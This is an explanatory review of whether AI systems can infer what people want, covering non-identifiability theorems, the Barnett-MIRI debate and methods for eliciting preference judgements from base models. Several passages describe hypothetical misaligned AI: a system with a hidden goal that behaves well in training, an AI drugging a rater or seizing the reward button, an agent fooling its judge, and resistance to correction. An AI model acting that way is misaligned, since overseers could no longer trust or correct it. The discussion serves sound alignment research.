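Writing is also behaviour, so the policy π can include every sentence the owner would ever write, and the theorem then applies to all of it. Suppose she wants to pay late and to admit it, but reliably fails at everything she tries. She will then write that she meant to pay, just as an owner who did mean to pay would. Nothing she writes, even in a letter to her sister, can rule out that she wants to pay late.

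The text describes very well how people tell wants from mistakes. Someone who uses the network has to add the assumption that this description is correct, or at least good enough. The assumption can be as simple as mostly believing people when they sincerely describe what they want and where they went wrong. Hardly anyone would object to that in the case of the reversed owner, so the theorem seems to leave only a small practical gap there.

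The gap is wider where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The owner's sister may call the delay laziness, a psychologist may call it present bias, and the owner may say she values quiet evenings. A network can predict all three opinions, but "mostly believe them" doesn't settle which one an assistant should act on.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more principled assumption, resource rationality, which treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, the owner may move the bill out of habit because planning takes effort. Her decisions after long thought would then be better evidence of what she wants than her actions when tired. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption might avoid the theorem's conclusion because it limits the kinds of decision procedure people could have.

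Limits on computation would not be enough on their own. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalizing explanations for long running times does not rule out the one in which the owner wants nothing, because her procedure takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. The further assumption that people act for reasons does rule it out. That assumption is reasonable but normative, so it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point that some normative assumption is needed.

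### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the search for R, which is that preferences leave out people's reasons. Two owners might both save the jigsaw for different reasons. One loves the picture, and the other promised her daughter that they would finish it together. Their preferences match today, but once the puzzle is finished, the second owner may be glad to clear it off the table. To predict what people would endorse in new situations, a system needs to know their reasons. These often involve concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate.

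A single scale of reward also assumes that people can always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that if an annotation task forces her to choose, the data will record a preference she doesn't have. People in this position often fall back on some secondary criterion, partly at random. A reward model trained on an even split of such choices will give both options the same score, just as it would if people were indifferent between them.

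Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. The owner might judge a delay by what it costs, how peaceful it makes her evening, and whether it is fair to the company that sent the bill. Choices alone may reveal too little about these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models could help, because the models appear to learn how people use evaluative words. They would build that knowledge into a more structured model of human thinking, because they consider language models poor models of people on their own. They also want an assistant to follow standards for good assistance agreed by the people it affects, rather than maximise anyone's preferences.

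Much of the field does not yet make such distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on maximising some measure of utility, and 91% did not specify which groups of people held the values.

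Some of these figures are less surprising given how the papers were chosen. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Papers that build on preference training naturally discuss preferences. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed about what counts as a definition. Pairs of them gave the same answer 75% of the time, but their agreement score was only 0.22 after correcting for chance (1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentage based on those judgments is therefore uncertain, though a separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, also found that researchers often use the term "value alignment" imprecisely. When a paper reports that a model has learned human values,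 readers may want to check whether the test measured anything beyond which of two answers people picked.

### What unlimited text could and could not identify

A network with unlimited text, unlimited capacity and perfect training would give every continuation exactly the probability with which people write it. Its predictions would reflect how often people in the owner's position say they wish they had paid, which excuses their sisters accept, and how the answers differ between countries. They would even reflect people's normative assumptions, as facts about what people believe.

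The network still could not choose between two explanations that lead to the same text. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If an observer starts out thinking the ordinary owner is 1,000 times as likely as the reversed one, the odds will still be 1,000 to 1 after a trillion letters, set entirely by the observer's starting assumptions. The network also could not learn about wants that leave no trace in anyone's writing.

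Other methods could resolve some of this ambiguity. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a biased user can look just like an unbiased user whose environment has a different scale. A system that talks to the owner could change her situation and see how she responds, or ask her a new question. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text allows neither. But such experiments only distinguish between explanations that predict different responses, so they could not tell the reversed owner from the ordinary one, since both would respond in exactly the same way.

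Observing a person's internal reasoning might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he will. Calling fits both of these opposite wants, but the steps in her reasoning differ, so someone who could read those steps, and knew what each one stood for, could tell which want she had.

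A text predictor works only from text. It might correctly predict that the owner will snap at anyone who hands her the bill tonight and thank them next week, but someone else has to decide which reaction counts as what she wants.

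## The view that knowing what people want is not the hard part

Some researchers accept that an AI system could learn everything about its owner's wishes, but they still worry. They think the hard parts are getting the system to care about those wishes, in the sense that its choices aim at them, and finding a version of them that a very powerful system could safely pursue. Well-known proponents of this view include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI more capable than people.

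In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should have made all three more optimistic. They disagreed at length, and much of the dispute was about what they had meant in essays and talks years earlier.

### What the old stories were about

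The best known of these is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that can reset time. Its user chooses how likely a reset is after each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin ends up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

In Yudkowsky's example, the pump's user is in a wheelchair, and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes resets less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and would let the family dog die to save her but would rather not. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish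 is safe unless it contains a person's entire morality, and that the information this requires is finite but not small.

The pump has no intelligence, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand people. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying he had never meant it to. He said the story is about how much information has to get into an AI's goals, and that he had always expected a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) to predict human values well. Still, the user's immediate problem is that they can't write a function that scores outcomes as they would. Barnett thinks language models have made this problem much easier.

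He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's write-ups of the example, says it was meant to show how hard it is to write a formal description of even a small task such that a system maximising that description would do the task and cause no serious harm. He says it was never a forecast that AI would be bad at filling cauldrons.

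### What Barnett claimed

Barnett distinguished an AI that understands human values from a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. Such an AI doesn't necessarily provide that function, because it might lie or stay silent. He argued that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because it could identify good outcomes about as well as an average person and would do so when asked.

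In the kitchen example, someone could describe the result of each plan to the model, ask how good that result is, and rank the plans by the answers instead of by how bare the table looks in a photograph. Putting the jigsaw in a bin bag would then score badly, even though it clears the table.

Barnett calls providing such a function the value identification problem, and he says MIRI had treated it as hard. For example, Soares wrote in a 2016 paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. Soares replied to Barnett by quoting the paper's abstract, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. The two statements are compatible, and they suggest that he expected difficulty both in extracting preferences and in getting a machine to act on them.

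Barnett did not claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values, though many readers thought he did. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values or that alignment as a whole had become easy. Bensinger eventually told Barnett that he now better understood the distinction between a usable function and mere skill with language, but he did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

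### Whether the order of events matters

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Soares recalled telling people at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. On their account, they had expected good answers like GPT-4's, so those answers were weak evidence about the hard part.

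This only partly answers Barnett, because GPT-4 is not a superintelligence. If AI had come to understand values only once it was too powerful to control, that would have been too late to help anyone build it safely. Instead, people got a fairly good judge of outcomes that they could question, test and use in training other systems. Yudkowsky probably expected less time between AI understanding values and becoming too powerful to control. In an old exchange, he praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Barnett also quotes someone on MIRI's side admitting that language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 came earlier than expected.

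Yudkowsky granted that language models might help a little if they end up at the centre of advanced AI, since developers might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of the AI's thinking. But he thought the success of deep learning was much worse news, because nobody understands the networks' inner workings well.

### Why caring might be harder than knowing

Bensinger argued that we should expect a system to learn facts about people more easily than it acquires the right goals, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about economics and chemistry too, so training it to perform well in almost any field helps to correct the fault. Such training may not correct bad goals, since a system that doesn't care about people may predict the movements of stars just as well as one that does.

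A commenter objected that developers can use training to correct bad behaviour as well as factual errors. If half of the training examples reward the system for treating people well, it loses as much reward for wrong choices as for wrong facts. As it improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler and the corrections more precise. For instance, a system that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions.

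Bensinger answers that training evaluates only a system's behaviour. Suppose developers want a system to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that producing diamonds now will best help it calculate them, it will score as well as a system that wants diamonds, so training will not favour either. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, except that here people have to infer what a machine wants.

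The argument shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with a bad goal, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. Another commenter asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, who sympathises with MIRI's position, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the difficulty is getting powerful systems to care robustly, which would require them to apply those preferences correctly in new situations, have no competing goals, and stay reliable under much stronger optimisation. This version of the view is easier to test, and later sections cover experiments on whether training attaches goals to concepts a model already has.

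### Two meanings of "human values"

Soares also doubted that GPT-4's moral answers identify the right goal. He wrote that the hard part was finding a concept that remains good when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can, and never working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre.

One commenter thought the two sides were partly talking past each other, because they meant different things by "human values":

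- For Barnett and most of the other commenters, human values are what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations.
- For MIRI, they are what people would endorse after long reflection. Yudkowsky's name for one version of this is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further.

The difference is close to the one between stated and idealised preferences. GPT-4 can report stated preferences, and so can a stranger. Finding idealised preferences might take new moral ideas and arguments, which the commenter compared to making original discoveries in science. As evidence, they cited a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that no set of training examples can fully mark the boundaries of "good", since people would have to argue about cases they haven't yet imagined. The commenter also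 wasn't sure that the second definition is coherent.

Barnett agreed that this described Yudkowsky's most ambitious goal, but not the minimum needed for safety. Yudkowsky had advised people to begin with an AI that performs limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Around 2015, he thought this might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett argued that GPT-4 was real progress on describing such tasks, because it could infer the unstated conditions in a request and ask about ambiguous ones.

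The diagnosis fits Soares well, because he thinks few people have formed an explicit concept of what the long-term future should be optimised for, so nobody could simply find that concept in a brain or a language model and use it. The diagnosis fits Bensinger less well. He denied that the dispute depends on superhuman moral judgement, and said he would be satisfied with an AI that helped to build the technology for running human minds on computers and then shut itself down. Such an AI might never need to think about anything outside one room. He still expects it to be hard to build, partly because training for competence works against a willingness to accept correction, and partly because developers can't safely let a system practise not destroying the world. The two meanings explain some of the quarrel, but the disagreement about whether training can produce even a modest goal would remain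 if everyone agreed on definitions.

Barnett asked for a moral ability that people have and language models would still lack by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models then in development to propose an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want on reflection. Passing the test would show that a model could recognise for itself how hard it is to name a good goal directly. However, Soares called it only a tangential test of the ability he had in mind and warned that passing would not solve the problem.

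Soares does not think it especially hard to specify good values indirectly, if a system can be told to pursue whatever careful people would choose after reflection. But he thinks it would be much riskier to tell it to pursue whatever GPT-4's model of a person would choose, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could grow into large differences in the final goal.

### Whether a usable function makes caring easier

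Bensinger compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good. A short program can do either, and we don't think the telephone solved part of alignment. One reply was that the stranger would know little about the decision and would answer slowly, whereas a language model could take in far more context and judge millions of cases during training. If the model were part of the planner, it could also use the planner's knowledge of what each action would lead to. These advantages make the model a more useful judge, but they don't make a planner act on its judgments.

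The commenters also disagreed about why the complexity of values matters. Suppose developers had no influence over an AI's goals and it acquired them by something like a lottery. A goal that takes N bits to write down would be chosen with a probability of about 1 in 2^N. Complex human values would almost certainly not be chosen, but even a simple 50-bit goal would have a chance of only about 1 in 10^15. In this extreme case complexity adds little to the argument, because the lack of influence alone makes success very unlikely. Complexity matters more if developers can control some of the bits but not all.

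A system that already has a concept of what people want may need far fewer bits. If its model of the world contained 1,000 candidate concepts, about 10 bits would be enough to pick one, though training would still have to pick the right one. Bensinger thinks an AI would need many bits for any of three goals, but he expects one that accepts correction to need fewer than one that behaves like a trustworthy person, and far fewer than one that pursues coherent extrapolated volition.

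Barnett's proposal was roughly to ask a future model how good each outcome is and to use its answers as the reward when training an agent. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working, provided that someone also found a way to make the agent pursue the intended reward. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, asked exactly what the agent would then be pursuing. It could be any of these:

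- outcomes that the judging model rates as good
- outcomes that the judging model would rate as good if nobody had tampered with it
- outcomes that are good for people.

Barnett meant the second. An agent with that goal would have no reason to tamper with the judge, but it would have a reason to produce a harmful text if it found one that fooled an untampered judge. Kokotajlo also thought that reliably giving an agent any intended goal, including in situations unlike its training, was most of the alignment problem. A later section covers what happens when a planner searches hard for high scores.

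### Where the two sides stand now

In comments under the essay on wishes in October 2024, Barnett argued that a good scoring function turns the problem of making an AI care about something complicated into the easier one of making it care about the function's output. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect function might simplify only some approaches, and that these would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything. The function also has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable AI may get the same result by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett was more hopeful about supervision because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and because tools without goals of their own could help people check what an AI does.

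About a year after his original post, Barnett wrote that he had worded it carelessly but had not changed his mind. His restatement puts less weight on language models' statements about outcomes and more on their behaviour. He recalls that around 2015 many people writing about AI safety imagined a system that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. The goal might be a Python formula or an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, so he thinks this worry was misguided, at least for current models. He also accepts that values specified at a human level could have strange flaws when a system optimises for them to the extreme, and that people would need better ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

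Bensinger has conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of giving a system the intended goal. But he, Yudkowsky and Soares have not accepted that GPT-4 made this much easier. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows that their conclusion has not softened.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has criticised one of the book's central arguments. His *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* addresses a question that bears on both halves of MIRI's case. Developers have little room for error if a safe AI needs motivations very close to a person's, but a rougher grasp of what people want may be enough if it mainly needs to follow instructions and accept correction. Carlsmith's wider plan for building powerful AI safely relies on limiting what systems can do as well as shaping what they want.

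Others have become more confident than Barnett. One argument from 2026 divides alignment into four tasks: choosing values, getting them into a system, keeping them there, and making sure they lead to acceptable results in every situation. On this account, nobody could begin the second task before language models, but developers can now study it and get better at it. The other three remain unsolved, since users can still trick models into ignoring their values, and most models have had to keep to them only for the length of a conversation. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger could accept much of this but would still deny that getting a model to behave well in conversation has shown how to give a superintelligence a goal.

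## Whether preference judgements can be read out of a model that has only been pretrained

Barnett based his argument on GPT-4, whose sensible answers may depend heavily on post-training. Base models allow a cleaner test, but they answer questions badly. When researchers asked the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights which of two responses to a request was more helpful and harmless, it did no better than chance.

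A pretrained network might answer a question about helpfulness badly because it has learned nothing about helpfulness, or because a program for continuing text handles the question poorly, as Laubrock found with negated statements. Researchers have therefore looked for judgements in sets of labels that fit together, in the geometry of a network's internal numbers, and in the probabilities it gives to whole responses.

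### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a base model and a pile of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for the set of True and False labels with the highest score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

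D is the set of claims with their labels. P(D), the mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label when shown all the other claims and labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions, and it usually starts at 50.

Suppose there are four claims about the kitchen. The first is that moving the jigsaw on a tray is more helpful than binning it, and the second is the reverse. The third is that putting the bill by the owner's keys is more helpful than shredding it, and the fourth is the reverse of that. With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

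| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray and keys are better | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Bin and shredder are better | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Tray and shredder are better | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All four claims are true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third labelling scores badly because no single idea explains both of its choices. The second is coherent, since "unhelpful" is as definite a concept as "helpful". It scores lower than the first only because the claims contain the word "helpful" and the model has learned how people use that word. So although ICM needs no labels, someone still has to name the concept.

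The last labelling gets the highest score even though it contains two contradictory pairs. The formula counts each pair twice, but the resulting penalty of 4 is too small to matter when α is 50. Wen and colleagues also found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. It then picks another claim, gives it the label that the model finds more probable, and repairs any contradiction by choosing the best-scoring consistent pair of labels. If the score rises, the new labels stay. If the score falls by Δ, they stay with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. A drop of 5 points is accepted 61% of the time at a temperature of 10 but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1.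 The search can therefore recover from a bad start, but rarely accepts large drops in score later on.

Wen and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a collection of requests that each come with two candidate responses. They had the 70-billion-weight Llama base model label 2,048 comparisons, fine-tuned it on its own labels, and tested it on 933 more. They used the majority view of four people as the true label, and the model agreed with it 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 65.5% after fine-tuning on crowd workers' labels, with one worker per comparison, and 65.2% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels. Wen and colleagues report that ICM also matched fine-tuning on the true labels.

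Each training label reflects one worker's mistakes and tastes, while the test uses a majority, which smooths them out. The model's lead over the crowd workers therefore doesn't show that it judges helpfulness better than people do. The result also depended heavily on I(D), because without it the search nearly always gave every comparison the same label. The same model got 50% when asked directly, and the gap between that and 68% matters more for the question about pretraining than the lead over the workers.

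A faster version of ICM also worked on the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on 5,000 comparisons that the model had labelled itself and another on high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. A third reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average, with the one based on the model's own labels ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. The human labels still produced the more accurate reward model on average. On two of the hardest test sets it reached 66%, while most of the others stayed near chance.

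### How little help the model needs

The elaborate search may not be necessary. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a single example comparison with a randomly chosen label before each Alpaca question. Accuracy came within one percentage point of that from prompts with correctly labelled examples. A random label carries no information about which response is better, so the example could only have shown the model what sort of question it faced, and the judgement had to come from earlier training.

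This strengthens the case that the base model has the knowledge and weakens the case for ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM on Alpaca. Its labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before it had finished a batch of 256, although the original researchers confirmed the settings. Shrivastava's group also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which may have made the base model look worse than it was when prompted directly.

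Human labels still help. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved by roughly 10 points. The simple self-labelling methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. They conclude that large training runs probably teach the model something new. On Alpaca, that could be a better understanding of what people find helpful or the habits of the people who labelled Alpaca, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

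### Moral judgements and pleasant afternoons

Helpfulness is a vague standard, and much of it concerns whether a response is competent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements in four base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They sampled 2,024 yes-or-no claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowd judgements on everyday conduct. One claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice. In every model, ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time.

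Another test of ICM used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). On commonsense questions, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, the accuracy of the Llama model with 8 billion weights rose from 65% when asked directly to 86% with ICM. On utilitarian questions, its accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%, and that of the 70-billion-weight version only from 76% to 82%.

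The weak result matters because the utilitarian questions are about which of two experiences is more pleasant, and that is closer to what people want than right and wrong are. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of weighing outcomes, but the wording of the prompt may also contribute. In one pair, somebody spends an afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles each time he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The prompt's first question is which statement is more *useful*, and its second is whether A is more *pleasant* than B. A parent could reasonably answer those two questions differently.

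Alizadeh and colleagues report one more improvement, on 8,094 statements that people of a particular group have a particular human right. The base models failed to affirm 12% of these on average, and ICM failed to affirm 4.1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the right answer is always True, so ICM's tendency to give everything the same label would help it.

### A direction for wellbeing

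An older, much simpler method had already done fairly well on the utilitarian questions. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network produces to summarise a text. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, without using labels. They scored each scenario by how far along that direction it lies and counted the scenario with the higher score as the more pleasant one. They used a small logistic model to determine which end of the direction means "pleasant".

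With OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction gave the right answer 73.9% of the time. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole ETHICS dataset. Freire and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from four families and found that accuracy did not fall as the models got larger, provided they used enough directions.

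The result is striking for so little work, and it suggests that ICM's 60% on the smaller Llama understates what networks can represent about pleasantness, although the two studies used different models and samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But OpenAI built the embedding model to produce embeddings, so it isn't a plain base model. The direction may also simply reflect how cheerful the words are, since that may well be the biggest difference among descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant episodes.

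One critic objected that ETHICS has little to do with human values, and argued that a network that can predict the choices of a very simple pleasure-counting utilitarian has learned roughly as much about them as one with a direction for "how much is this like a chair". That seems too harsh, since people do care about pleasure, but the task covers only a small part of what they care about. In the kitchen example, a pleasantness score would correctly favour saving the jigsaw, but it would also favour hiding the bill, since an evening without a bill is more pleasant.

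### The reward implied by preference training

Both methods described so far require someone to ask about a named concept or decide what a direction means. A third approach tries to extract a reward from the model's ordinary token probabilities. It comes from the mathematics of preference training, which usually rewards a model for good responses but penalizes it for drifting from its starting point.

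For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y, let π_ref(y) be its probability before preference training, and let r(y) be its reward. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The sum runs over all possible responses, and β sets the price of drifting. (This β is not the one in Boltzmann rationality.) The part with the logarithm adds up to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much π differs from π_ref. The solution, known as the KL-regularised policy, is

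π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

If you substitute this for r(y), the first formula becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the formula is largest when π equals π*.

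Suppose the model originally gave the tray plan a probability of 0.2 and the box plan 0.8, and their rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, as in the earlier example. If β is 1, Z is 2.80, and training moves the probabilities to 0.53 and 0.47. The tray plan's higher reward makes it slightly more likely than the box plan, even though it started out much less likely.

The last formula can also be used in reverse, to recover the difference between two rewards. Anyone with copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning can compute the log ratio, which is 0.97 for the tray plan and −0.53 for the box plan. These differ by 1.5, as the original rewards did. The log ratio leaves out the term β ln Z, but that term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues made this point in 2023, which is why people sometimes say that every language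 model is secretly a reward model.

For a model that has only been pretrained, though, this reward gives no information about preferences. The log ratio measures what preference training changed. Without that training, the models before and after are the same, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0 for every response.

### Next-token predictions as a hidden reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that there is a reward in any model trained to predict the next token, with no earlier copy to compare it with. They treat writing as a series of choices. The situation s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. For each possible token the network computes a raw score called a logit, f(s, a), and turns the logits into probabilities:

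π(a|s) = exp(f(s, a)) / Σ exp(f(s, a′))

The sum runs over every token a′ that could come next. Reinforcement learning has a formula of the same shape. A Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. If the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, its best policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

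V(s) is the value of being in situation s, with the variety bonus given a weight of 1 to keep the formulas short. The two expressions for π match if the logits are the Q-values, as *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) also points out.

A matching shape proves little by itself, so Li and colleagues add an argument about learning. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. One version of it picks the Q-function that makes Q(s, a) − V(s) as large as possible, on average, over the choices people actually made. But Q(s, a) − V(s) is just ln π(a|s), and pretraining already makes that as large as it can. The two procedures therefore have the same solution. The reward for a single token is its Q-value minus the value of the situation it leads to, s′:

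r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When you add up the tokens of a whole response, the values in the middle cancel. If the value after the last token counts as zero, what remains is

r(response) = ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

For example, a tiny model might answer "What should I do with the jigsaw?" in two tokens. The first is "Keep" (logit 2) or "Bin" (logit 1). The second is "it" or "some", with logits of 3 and 0 after "Keep", and 1 each after "Bin". The values are ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31 for the prompt, ln(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05 after "Keep", and ln(e¹ + e¹) = 1.69 after "Bin".

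| Response | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it" | 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.70 |
| "Bin it" | 1 − 1.69 = −0.69 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 1.64 means that people would prefer "Keep it" about 84% of the time.

The rewards for single tokens mean very little. If you add 5 to both logits after "Keep", every probability stays the same, but the two rewards for "Keep it" change to −6.05 and 8. Pretraining depends only on the probabilities, so it determines the difference between two responses' total rewards but not how each total is divided among tokens. The difference is the logarithm of how many times more probable one response is than the other.

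### Whether probable text is good text

The hidden reward ranks responses by how likely people are to write them. This is also a ranking by what people want only if the training text consists of nearly optimal choices by experts, an assumption that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states explicitly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They get a single reward by assuming in advance how writers turn wants into words. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they fix the decision procedure p, which then determines the reward R.

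The proof is correct, but it assumes that what people write shows what they want. That assumption is reasonable for a set of carefully written answers but hard to believe for the web, where people write spam, insults and messages they regret. Under this reward, a common insult scores higher than a rare kind remark. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof but describes the reward more modestly, as a measure of the logical consistency of the training data.

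Even with ideal writers, the guarantee is loose. Li and colleagues prove that the predicted preference between two responses is off by at most ε × H/2, where H is the length in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any log probability. For a response of 200 tokens and a largest error of only 0.01, the limit is 1, which is already the largest error a probability can have.

The experiments by Li and colleagues look much better than the theory, but they don't show that preference judgements can be read out of a model that has only been pretrained. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, their method picked the better response 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four specially trained reward models. But the model they used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. In another experiment they trained a base model on its own hidden reward, which raised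 its average on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. That result concerns mathematics rather than preferences. The base model was also a Qwen model, and Wen and colleagues note that Qwen models improve on such tests even when the rewards are random.

A more basic problem with scoring the exact words of a response is that the probability of a message is divided among its possible phrasings. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.3 to telling the owner that her jigsaw is safe, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and 0.1 to one stock phrase that ignores the question. The reassurance is three times as probable as the stock phrase, but each phrasing of it scores lower, at 0.03.

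Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a severe version of this in log-ratio rewards. They trained reward models in pairs, with both models in a pair starting from the same language model and learning from the same preferences. One computed its score from the network's activations, as an ordinary reward model does, and the other from the log ratio. The training data favoured four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still perfect, but the log-ratio models were right about 2% of the time.

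That is far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one word takes probability away from other words that could stand in the same place, including its synonyms, so training can push a paraphrase of a good answer down. In more realistic tests the gap was smaller, and it sometimes reversed:

| Test, after training on general chat preferences | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
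| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues studied rewards from preference training, so they did not test Li and colleagues' method directly. But both methods score the exact words, and the gap remained when Razin and colleagues left out the comparison with the earlier model. In the agreement test, the base models' activations already separated agreement from disagreement well enough to rank about 97% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. The models represented what the sentences meant, and the problem came from using the exact wording to read out their judgement.

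### What was in the training text

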